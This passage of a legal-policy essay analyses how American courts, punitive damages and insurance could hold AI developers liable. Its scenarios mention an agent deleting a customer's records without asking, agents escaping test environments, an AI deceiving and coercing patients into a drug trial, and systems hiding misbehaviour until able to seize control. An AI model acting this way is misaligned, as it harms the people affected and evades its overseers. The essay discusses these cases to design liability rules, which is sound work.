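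If a criminal used a model to write a worm that shut down hospitals in both states, a jury in one might decide whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, while a judge in the other might hold that the developer had no duty to the hospitals. The developer probably trains one model for the whole country, so a strict rule in a few large states could improve safety everywhere. But the developer may find it cheaper to compensate victims in those states than to make its model safer. In the earlier example, $2 million of testing reduced expected harm by $2.5 million. If only states with 20 percent of the losses hold the developer liable, the testing saves it just $500,000 in expected damages, even if every victim in those states recovers in full.

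### Ways to widen a case

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. In a suit for damages, the result binds all the members who do not opt out. A lawyer who would turn down one customer's $20 overcharge may take a class action worth $100 million. In federal court, the class must be too large for everyone to join individually, its members must share questions of law or fact, and its representatives must have claims typical of the class and protect the other members' interests. If the class seeks damages, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones.

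That last requirement is often the obstacle in injury cases. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement of asbestos claims because the members had been exposed to different products over different periods, and some were not ill. Authors whose books a company took from the same pirate library can meet the requirement much more easily, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action of that kind. People whom a chatbot has harmed psychologically would have more trouble meeting it, because each had different conversations and a different medical history. Companies can also write terms of use that require customers to go to private arbitration one at a time, and courts usually enforce them. Those terms do not normally bind bystanders, who never agreed to them. A class action does not remove Schauer's worry either, because, as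 he and Zeckhauser point out, any competent lawyer will choose an unusually sympathetic person to represent the class.

For serious injuries that differ from person to person, federal courts often consolidate the individual suits. A panel of judges can send cases from around the country to one judge if the cases share a question of fact and the transfer would be convenient and efficient. That judge supervises the exchange of evidence and often holds a few test trials, called bellwethers. The verdicts do not bind the other plaintiffs, but they show both sides what juries think of the evidence, which helps them agree on a settlement. Several bellwethers also represent the whole group of cases better than one lawsuit would, provided the judge does not let each side pick only cases that favor it.

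Consolidation covers only the pretrial stages of federal cases. Under *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998), the judge must send any unresolved case back to its original court for trial, unless the parties agree otherwise. In April 2025 the panel sent copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft from California and New York to a single judge in Manhattan. This avoids much repeated work but concentrates even more influence in one courtroom, which is what Solow-Niederman feared.

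A city can sue over a public nuisance without identifying which residents it has hurt, and the court can order the defendant to remove the danger or pay for its removal. A private plaintiff usually has to show that she suffered a different kind of harm from the rest of the public. Any plaintiff must show interference with a right shared by the public, and some courts also require the defendant to have controlled the source of the harm. In 2008 Rhode Island's highest court threw out a verdict against lead paint manufacturers because it found no interference with a public right and because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint once it was on people's walls. But in 2017 a California appeals court held lead paint companies liable because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. Under Rhode Island's approach, a developer that runs a model on its own servers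 would be easier to sue than one that has published the weights and can no longer withdraw them.

Attorneys general can act even when no victim comes forward. States used this power against tobacco and opioid companies, and several are now using it against OpenAI. A state that sues in federal court to protect its people must have an interest of its own, such as the general health of its population, and cannot simply take over the claims of particular residents. Many cases rely instead on state consumer protection statutes, which limit which conduct the attorney general can challenge and which remedies they can seek.

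Suits by attorneys general address harms without plaintiffs better than any of the other devices do. But an attorney general still has to find out about the harm and decide that it deserves part of a limited budget. Most attorneys general are elected politicians, so they have a conflict of interest if the harm is deception that helped their own party win. The First Amendment also protects much false political speech, no matter who sues.

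### Whether *Trump v. CASA* protects AI companies

A plaintiff who wants to change a company's conduct toward everyone may prefer an injunction to damages. Federal judges used to issue universal injunctions, which stopped the government from applying a policy to anyone. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), six Supreme Court justices held that these orders probably exceed the powers Congress gave federal courts in 1789. The case concerned an executive order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. The Court reasoned that an injunction protecting a pregnant plaintiff's child gives her complete relief, and that protecting other people's children would not make her relief more complete. An injunction may therefore go only as far as the plaintiffs' own relief requires, although other people may benefit incidentally.

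The decision left open other routes to broad relief. *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) lists class actions, suits by states and associations, and statutes that authorize broader remedies. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* counts 16 cases in which judges issued a new nationwide injunction against the government after the decision.

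How far an order against an AI company reaches depends largely on whether the court can limit the remedy to the plaintiff. If Harlan wants the developer's agent to ask before deleting anything, the developer can add that safeguard to Harlan's account alone. But a court cannot protect one plaintiff from an escaping model without protecting everyone else. The majority in *CASA* accepted that a broader order may be right where a narrower one would not work, as with some public nuisances. Lawyers writing for Thomson Reuters (2025) add that only the named plaintiffs can enforce such an order. If Harlan settled or lost interest, the developer's other customers could not enforce it instead.

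Technology companies have already used *CASA* to challenge broad injunctions. Google objected that an injunction won by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, governed its dealings with more than half a million app developers and other businesses that were not in the case. The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, rejected that argument in July 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *How New Restrictions on Universal Injunctions Could Change Litigation Strategies*. Apple lost on the same point in the Ninth Circuit's *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2025). Apple's case is the closer parallel for AI because that injunction rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which the nonprofits are using to try to freeze frontier AI. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of Apple's case (MLex's *US Supreme Court to review Epic Games-Apple injunction compliance dispute*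 (2026)). In any event, *CASA* interprets a federal statute and does not bind state courts, where the nonprofits and Florida are suing.

The part of Apple's appeal that the Supreme Court did accept could matter more for AI. According to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026), a 2021 order barred Apple from prohibiting app developers' links to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of 12 to 27 percent on purchases made through them. The trial judge held Apple in contempt and banned the commission entirely. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but thought the total ban went too far. Apple argues that a company should be in contempt only if it violates the wording of an order, not just its spirit. If the Supreme Court agrees, a judge who wants to restrain an AI developer will have to foresee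 each workaround and forbid it explicitly in the order, including for models that may not exist yet.

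## Do courts decide fast enough for AI?

Epic Games sued Apple in 2020, won a court order in 2021, and was still arguing in 2026 about what the order meant. App stores change slowly enough for a ruling to be useful even after such a delay. AI companies may replace their best models several times while a case like that is pending, so a court can end up judging a product that is no longer in use.

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argued in May 2026 that courts had fallen too far behind. The big legal questions about generative AI were obvious by late 2022, above all whether a company may train a model on copyrighted text without permission. More than three years later, American courts had not settled that question, although by one count plaintiffs had filed 105 copyright suits against AI companies. In the best-known suit, *New York Times v. OpenAI*, the court's list of filings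 and orders had more than 1,300 entries, and Wilf-Townsend saw no sign that even the trial court would resolve the case soon.

The number of suits and the docket have both grown. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that maps the litigation, showed 85 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States in February 2026 (*map of ai copyright lawsuits*, 2026) and 139 by August 31 (*Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*, 2026). Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight more in November. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, links to docket filings numbered as high as 2,462.

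A long docket does not prove that a case is stuck. The entry numbers seem to cover all of the dozen or so suits consolidated before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, and he added to them on November 6 by accepting 56 briefs from outsiders. The dates are better evidence of the pace. The *Times* sued in December 2023, and it was September 2026 before the parties asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on whether training is fair use. They had finished their written arguments in the authors' part of the case by late November, according to Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), but Stein had not yet scheduled a hearing.

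The trial court is therefore closer to an answer than it was in May. But the losing side will almost certainly appeal, and earlier lawsuits over copying on this scale lasted about a decade. Authors sued Google over its scanning of library books in 2005, and the case ended in 2016. Oracle's suit over code in Google's Android phones ran from 2010 to 2021.

### What changed in the meantime

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

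The parties in the OpenAI case spent much of that time arguing about chat logs. In December 2025, OpenAI objected to three orders to hand over ChatGPT conversations, in a filing numbered 935 on the docket (OpenAI, 2025). In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce tens of millions of logs and an executive's diary, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*.

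The index measures paid work, not danger, but it gives an idea of how quickly a court's understanding of AI can go out of date. A judge who heard in October 2025 that agents fail at nearly all freelance projects, and still relied on that a year later, would have been badly misinformed.

How much delay matters depends on the legal question. Developers still train models on other people's text, so a ruling on fair use would be useful even if it came in 2028. Delay does more damage when the dispute is about how one model behaves. OpenAI removed GPT-4, which had produced the examples in the *Times*'s complaint, from ChatGPT in April 2025. If Harlan Freight sued today and its case moved at the same pace, no judge would rule on whether the developer had been careful enough before the end of 2029. Harlan could still collect its money, but an order specifying how the developer must fix that agent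 would probably be pointless by then.

### How delay can influence the ruling

Wilf-Townsend argues that delay affects how courts rule. While a case is pending, the company usually keeps operating. It signs up customers, investors pay for data centers, and other businesses build on its models. A ruling against the company would then hurt them all. Most of the important questions about AI are close enough for a judge to write a plausible opinion either way, so she can choose the less disruptive answer and has a strong reason to do so. Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of 2026. In about the same period, the OpenAI docket went from entry 1,082, about some of Microsoft's logs, to entry 1,266, about an expert's deposition.

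Delay favors whatever people do while they wait for the law to be settled, so it does not always help AI companies. A hospital that does not know who would pay for an AI system's mistakes may decide not to use the system until a court or legislature clarifies the law.

It is hard to test whether reliance changes rulings, since nobody can know how a judge would have ruled three years earlier. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) describes a growing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which favors fair use. Wilf-Townsend, who hopes the developers win, would predict this consensus, but one would also expect it if they simply have the better argument.

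There is some evidence against him. In the Meta case, Judge Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that losing copyright cases would stop AI, because companies expecting enormous revenue would find a way to pay for the books. On this view, courts can more easily rule against AI companies as the companies grow. Courts have also shut down popular technology. Record companies sued the music-sharing service Napster in December 1999, when it was six months old. By July 2001 a court order had forced it offline, although it had tens of millions of users. However, Napster had almost no revenue, and no other industry depended on it.

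A judge who wanted to soften a ruling against OpenAI could refuse an injunction and let the company pay damages instead, but copyright law makes even that expensive. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports the news publishers' claim that OpenAI copied 10.8 million of their works. A copyright owner who proves infringement can normally demand at least $750 per work, so if every article counted separately, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. According to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*, the federal government has told Judge Stein that training should not expose developers to broad liability.

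The argument applies much less to a claim like Harlan's, because no industry would collapse if a developer had to pay $750,000 or make its agent ask before deleting files. The argument applies most to the nonprofits that want a court to freeze frontier AI, because each year of waiting adds customers and investors whom a freeze would hurt.

### What *Bartz v. Anthropic* decided

Only one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), has cost an AI company a great deal of money, and the court did not forbid training. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Three authors sued in August 2024, and Judge Alsup ruled on fair use in June 2025.

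Alsup treated training and keeping a library as separate uses. He ruled that training was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the original books. Scanning the books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because it only replaced paper copies with more convenient digital ones. But Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, and later using some of them for training did not excuse the piracy.

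Only the piracy claim was left for a jury. Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of everyone who owned the rights to about 480,000 pirated books. The jury could have awarded from $750 to $150,000 per book, or from $360 million to $72 billion in total. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files.

Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training, and other judges are free to disagree with it. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, so he did not have to decide how the law treats a chatbot that does. Wilf-Townsend cites the case as an example of a judge finding a narrow basis for liability that leaves the industry's methods alone. That may be right, but the piracy was also the easier legal question.

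### What companies do before a judgment

Defenders of litigation can reply that companies change their behavior before a verdict, and Alsup's account of the evidence gives them some support. Before the authors sued, Anthropic had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024, when other authors were already suing OpenAI and Meta, it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find another source. It then spent many millions of dollars on printed books. But it kept the pirated copies and let early licensing talks with publishers lapse.

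In other industries, lawsuits have led to licenses. Warner Music settled with the song generator Suno in November 2025, and Suno promised to replace its models with ones trained on licensed music. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) tracks which news publishers are suing AI companies and which are signing deals with them. It is hard to tell how many of those deals the lawsuits caused, because a developer may be paying for access to fresh articles. Sag, who thinks training is fair use, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licenses bought for access or to avoid litigation do not prove that a broader market exists.

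Delay still weakens the threat of a lawsuit. A company that discounts future costs by 10 percent a year will treat a $100 million judgment six years away as a cost of about $56 million today, unless the court adds interest. The company may care even less if it expects to be very rich or bankrupt by then.

### The value of waiting

A quick ruling can be a bad one, especially if the first judge knows little about the technology. Slow discovery in the OpenAI case has at least produced evidence. OpenAI told Stein that its expert had searched 20 million chats and found 24 in which ChatGPT reproduced text word for word, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The count comes from one side in a contested case, but it bears directly on whether chatbots replace newspapers, and no judge could have had it in 2023.

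The important legal question can also change. The Wikimedia Foundation told Stein that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. An early ruling on training alone would not have addressed the second practice.

These are good reasons to wait if the harm is lost income, which a court can order repaid later, but not if the harm is irreversible. A judge who spends three years learning how an agent escapes from its test environment will understand the problem much better, but dozens of newer agents may have escaped by then.

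### A fast injunction and a slower appeal

Courts can act within weeks when they have to. Early in 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened to exclude it from military work. Anthropic sued, saying the government was punishing it for opposing the use of its models in lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin in California quickly granted a preliminary injunction. In August she ruled for Anthropic again and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

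Anthropic had also challenged a parallel designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, where it lost on September 25. Two of the three judges held that the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought a contractor's openness about its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covers. Lin's ruling remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one. The first order came quickly, but months later Anthropic still did not know whether the government could blacklist it.

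People who fear harm from an AI model will find it harder to get such a quick order. Anthropic could point to a specific government decision that was already hurting it, and the main dispute was about the government's reasons and legal powers. A plaintiff who says a model is dangerous would first need evidence from the developer. By mid-November, Florida had waited about seven weeks for a ruling on its motion against OpenAI.

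### Ways to speed up a case

*Bartz* took ten months from complaint to ruling, while the *Times* has waited almost three years for an answer to a similar question. *Bartz* moved faster largely because Anthropic skipped the usual motion to dismiss and asked for an early ruling on fair use, which Judge Alsup agreed to decide before considering whether to certify a class.

Alsup also ruled without waiting for missing evidence. Anthropic had not shown in the record exactly which copies it used for training, and the parties were still disputing a spreadsheet. The defendant must prove fair use, so Alsup held the gaps against Anthropic. This would not work as well in a negligence case, where the plaintiff has the burden of proof and the gaps would hurt the plaintiff. To hold them against the defendant, a court would have to shift that burden, as the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction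 doctrine would.

Federal judges have other ways to speed up a case. A judge considering a preliminary injunction can hold the full trial early, together with the injunction hearing. She can appoint a neutral expert, which might shorten arguments about what millions of logs contain. She can also let an appeals court answer a decisive legal question before the trial court has finished, as the judge in Thomson Reuters's case against Ross did in 2025. When state law is unsettled, many federal courts can put the question to the state's highest court. In Harlan's case, that could settle whether deleted records count as property and avoid years of appeals.

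Wilf-Townsend wants judges to use such tools more and legislatures to write rules that speed up litigation. The TikTok case shows how much a deadline can speed up a lawsuit. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok the following January unless its Chinese owner sold it, and that sent any challenge straight to the appeals court in Washington. TikTok sued in May, lost there in December, and lost in the Supreme Court on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline. The courts upheld the law even though the app had 170 million American users, but Congress had already taken responsibility for the disruption. The courts also mainly had to decide whether the law was constitutional. A deadline would help less in a suit like Harlan's, where the lawyers must first find out what the developer knew about its agent.

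## What happens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay?

Even a fast court can't collect money that a defendant doesn't have. If a jury puts 30 percent of the fault for Harlan Freight's $1.5 million loss on the small software firm that built the agent, the firm owes $450,000. If the firm has only $100,000 and no insurance, Harlan collects $100,000 from it. Many states would let Harlan recover the shortfall from the developer under a rule called joint and several liability, but that helps only if the developer can pay.

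Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Its victims go without full compensation. The threat of damages also deters less, because a company can't lose more than it has and so saves nothing by preventing harm beyond that amount.

### A $5 billion company and a $200 billion harm

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. Without precautions, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent. The developer can choose a basic, an advanced or a comprehensive safety program. The table shows the price of each program plus the expected harm that remains. A catastrophe would cost society the full $200 billion, but under strict liability the developer could lose only $5 billion.

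| Safety program | Price | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, at $400 million, but the company prefers the basic one, at $60 million. That choice saves the company $145 million and costs society an extra $1.61 billion. If the catastrophe happened, the victims would recover at most 2.5 cents on the dollar, and less if the company also owed money to lenders.

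Most frontier developers are much bigger than this. On the same figures, a company under strict liability would choose to buy the comprehensive program if it had more than $37.5 billion to lose. Google and Meta have far more than that, so for them the problem starts with larger harms. Anthropic is harder to judge because its reported revenue and losses don't show how much a court could collect. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026.

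### Whether negligence works better

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives such a company better incentives. In a catastrophe, it loses everything under strict liability, however careful it was, but under negligence it keeps its $5 billion if a jury decides it took reasonable care. It therefore has some reason to take any precaution that improves its chances with the jury, and its top lawyer could tell the executives that following best practice might save the company. She couldn't say this under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan expects that businesspeople and programmers, who may be less cautious, would then make more of the decisions.

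His figures only partly support him. If juries accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the company can spend $50 million and owe nothing after a catastrophe, which is less than the $60 million total for the basic program. But going from the advanced to the comprehensive program costs $150 million and removes $800 million of expected harm, so a court that applied Learned Hand's formula correctly would call the advanced program careless. The company would then have to spend $200 million to escape liability, and it would save money by buying the basic program and risking bankruptcy. In this example, the public is safer if the court requires less care than the formula does, because the company then buys the advanced program instead of the basic one.

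Juries are unpredictable, which helps a little. If a jury were certain to condemn the basic program, the company would still choose the advanced one, provided it thought a jury was more than 60 percent likely to accept it. Negligence might therefore cut the cost to society from about $2 billion to about $1 billion, but it would not persuade this company to buy the comprehensive program. The choice of rule matters less for richer companies. If courts required the comprehensive program, a company would buy it under negligence if it had more than $30 billion to lose, and under strict liability if it had more than $37.5 billion to lose.

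This is still a real objection to strict liability for catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would add strict liability while leaving negligence claims in place. But a company that must pay either way gains little from proving it was careful, except protection from punitive damages.

### Why a company facing ruin may take more risk

Ramakrishnan also imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would cost $1 trillion with the first release and $5 trillion with the second. The second is also more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it would do better to choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has some reason to choose the safer one, because a jury is less likely to find that choice negligent.

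A company close to bankruptcy has even more reason to gamble. Suppose a developer has $5 billion and expects to lose a $6 billion lawsuit. If it carries on carefully, its shareholders will get nothing. It could instead rush out a model that has a 30 percent chance of earning $4 billion. If the model succeeds, the shareholders keep $3 billion after the company pays the judgment. If the model fails or causes a catastrophe, they are no worse off, because shareholders don't have to pay a corporation's debts. The threat of more damages would not stop the company from taking this gamble, though lenders may be able to, and the managers may refuse because most people don't want to cause a disaster.

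### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Even a healthy company may take a gamble that is bad for everyone else. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil weighs a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion against a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected profit is $50 billion. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, the expected loss is $80 billion. The company would earn all the profit but bear almost none of the loss.

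Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers who cause a smaller accident pay punitive damages for the catastrophe they risked. These would cover harms that he calls "practically non-compensable", because nobody would survive to sue, the courts would no longer function, or the damages would be more than any company and its insurers could pay.

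He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer didn't intend this behavior, but before release the developer couldn't have been confident that any misbehavior would be so limited. The jury would award compensatory damages for the illnesses, then punitive damages for the much worse outcome that the developer had risked.

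*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post by Weil, gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the award. N is the expected non-compensable harm, meaning its size multiplied by its probability. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's type of accident is related to the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected harm to the plaintiff also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable accidents.

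Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. N is then $100 million and CT is $1 million. If the accident happens and one plaintiff suffers all the harm, CP is $100 million, which is 100 times CT. With only one type of accident, EP equals EA. The punitive award is therefore $100 million × 100 × 1, or $10 billion. When the developer decides whether to release the model, it faces a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion, so its expected cost is $100 million, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

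Weil also describes CT, less carefully, as the compensable harm the system has actually done. Under that definition, CT and the award would both be $100 million, and the developer's expected payment would be only $1 million, a hundredth of what it should be. For the proposal to work, CT has to mean the harm expected beforehand.

The last part of the formula makes punitive damages larger for more worrying accidents. Suppose that half of the 1 percent risk comes from deception, with an EP of 1, and half from billing errors, with an EP of 0.2, so EA is 0.6. A victim of deception would get about $16.7 billion in punitive damages, and a victim of a billing error about $3.3 billion. The developer would therefore have more reason to prevent deception than billing errors.

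### Whether American law would allow it

Under current law, a jury can award punitive damages only if the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly. Weil would drop this requirement, because a company may need a stronger incentive even if it was not reckless. He doubts courts will agree. A state legislature could change the rule, but he concedes that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue.

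The Constitution is a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a Utah jury had awarded a couple $145 million in punitive damages because their insurer had treated them dishonestly. The courts had settled on $1 million in compensatory damages for their actual losses. The US Supreme Court held that the punitive award violated the Due Process Clause. It refused to set a fixed limit but said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. Utah's highest court then reduced the punitive award to about $9 million.

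Weil's $10 billion award is 100 times the compensatory damages. If a court reduced it to nine times compensatory damages, the developer would pay $900 million. Its expected payment before release would be $9 million, only 9 percent of the expected harm from the catastrophe. The award would also be far larger than what juries normally award. *Taming Blockbuster Punitive Damages* uses "blockbuster" for awards above $100 million. Many states cap punitive damages by statute.

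*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is even harder to get around. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $79.5 million in punitive damages after hearing about other smokers who had died. The Supreme Court held that a state may not use punitive damages "to punish a defendant for injury that it inflicts upon nonparties" (quoted in Colby 2008). Almost everyone killed in Weil's hypothetical catastrophe would be a nonparty. Jurors may still consider harm to others when deciding how badly the defendant behaved, but each plaintiff may receive only her own share of the punishment, as Stier explains in *Judicial Review of Individual Punitive Damages Awards*. A jury could therefore hear about the risk of catastrophe and make a large award because of it, but it could not charge the developer for the whole risk.

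The Supreme Court has sometimes considered harm that never happened when reviewing punitive damages. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual losses, partly because the defendant's fraudulent scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But in *Williams* the Court explained that it had meant potential harm to the plaintiff. A patient deceived in the drug trial could cite the risk that the system would have killed her, but not the risk to everyone else.

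Weil replies that a statute announcing these damages in advance would give companies fair warning. This matters because the limits rest partly on the idea that a defendant must have notice of how severe its punishment could be, according to *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a study of the decision. But the *Williams* court also worried that a defendant cannot defend itself against claims by people who are not in court. Weil could answer that experts on both sides would address the catastrophic risk in detail at trial. This is a reasonable argument for changing the rule, but a trial judge would have to follow *Williams* until the Supreme Court accepted it.

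### Scarce warnings and disputed probabilities

Juries can award the damages Weil proposes only if the most dangerous models cause smaller accidents before a catastrophe. A very capable system might cause none, because it could behave well until it was able to do enormous harm, or misbehave without anyone noticing. Weil replies that a few accidents would be enough, and that in principle none need happen as long as developers expect that an accident will probably come before a catastrophe. He thinks some accidents probably will happen, because some systems would pursue only a narrow goal or would try to take control and fail. But he accepts that where such accidents are unlikely, governments will need other policies.

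Damages are also harder to collect when the smaller accidents that serve as warnings are rare. If the chance of the smaller accident were 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the award would have to be $1 trillion to produce the same expected payment. That would be as hard to collect as damages for the catastrophe itself. Even the original $10 billion award is twice what Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer could pay. A pending award of that size might also encourage the developer to gamble.

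The probabilities are also hard to estimate. If one expert puts the chance of the trillion-dollar catastrophe at one in a thousand and another puts it at one in a million, the punitive award for the same accident could be $100 billion or $100 million. Weil suggests testing models to estimate whether they could cause a catastrophe by a particular route and, if so, how likely they are to do so. Adding up the expected harm from each route would give a minimum value for N. As with foreseeability, jurors would have to judge the risk as it looked before the accident.

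The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a simpler method. Jurors would compare the accident with a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone, and a fixed formula would increase the award for each item that applied. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and doubts that it would limit jurors' discretion much, because many of the items are matters of degree.

Weil doesn't expect juries to be precise, but they already put figures on pain and suffering. A developer deciding whether to release a model responds to the average award it expects, so random errors should cancel out. But courts would reduce the highest awards under *State Farm*, and companies could not pay some of the others, while the low awards would stand. The average payment would therefore be too low even if juries had no bias.

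Weil (2024) also argues that regulators need to know more than juries do, because regulators must decide both how large a risk is and what companies should do about it. This is one reason he gives liability the leading role in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

A developer might also concentrate on preventing small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil admits this worries him, and his formula partly guards against it. If the developer halves the chance of the accident but a catastrophe remains just as likely, CT falls to $500,000 and the award for an accident doubles to $20 billion, so the expected punitive payment stays at $100 million. But this protection fails if the developer prevents every small accident, because then nobody can sue. It also fails if the developer can pay only $10 billion, since halving the chance of an accident would then halve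 the expected payment to $50 million. The companies that Weil most needs to influence are the most likely to benefit from this tactic.

### What insurance can add

Compulsory insurance could help with the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the law required Ramakrishnan's developer to insure the first $50 billion of harm, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out. The premium would be $500 million with the basic safety program, $250 million with the advanced one and $50 million with the comprehensive one. Adding the price of each program would bring the totals to $510 million, $300 million and $250 million. The developer would choose the comprehensive program because its total is the lowest, even though the developer has only $5 billion of its own.

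Weil would have regulators estimate how much harm a model could do and require insurance to match. A developer could release the model only if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. This would give an outsider a say before anyone was hurt, which would be useful if the developer's leaders didn't take the danger seriously. He would start by assuming that insurers cannot cover very large losses and let a developer prove otherwise. If the developer could buy a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would cover harm up to that amount, and punitive damages would apply only to the risk of larger harm.

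Insurers sell much less cover than this. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. With that amount of cover, the three totals would be $110 million, $100 million and $210 million, so the developer would choose the advanced program. AI companies have not been able to buy even that much. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though Semafor notes that people disputed the exact figure. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has promised to cover some other parties' losses without any upper limit.

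Insurers are trying to reduce their exposure. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Smaller insurers sell AI cover, but CSIS finds that they limit it to $25 million to $50 million per customer. That could easily pay for Harlan's records, but it would hardly affect a decision about a $200 billion risk.

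AI losses are hard to insure because many could happen at once. Fire insurance works because thousands of houses rarely burn on the same night, so premiums from the others pay for those that do. If thousands of companies use the same model, one defect could hurt them all, and their premiums would not cover the losses. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could not afford an error by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 claims.

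*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the same filing, Anthropic warned that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident. It repeated the warning about the industry in the November filing that the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs quote. Such warnings are weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but this one is useful evidence about insurance, because Anthropic would gain nothing by pretending it could not insure itself.

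The second problem is that the calculations above assume the insurer knows which safety program the developer has. If the insurer can't tell, it has to charge the same premium for all three, and the developer saves nothing on insurance by choosing a better one. CSIS reports that insurers cannot check how their customers use AI. They also lack records of past losses, partly because, as LawAI points out, victims may not know what part AI played.

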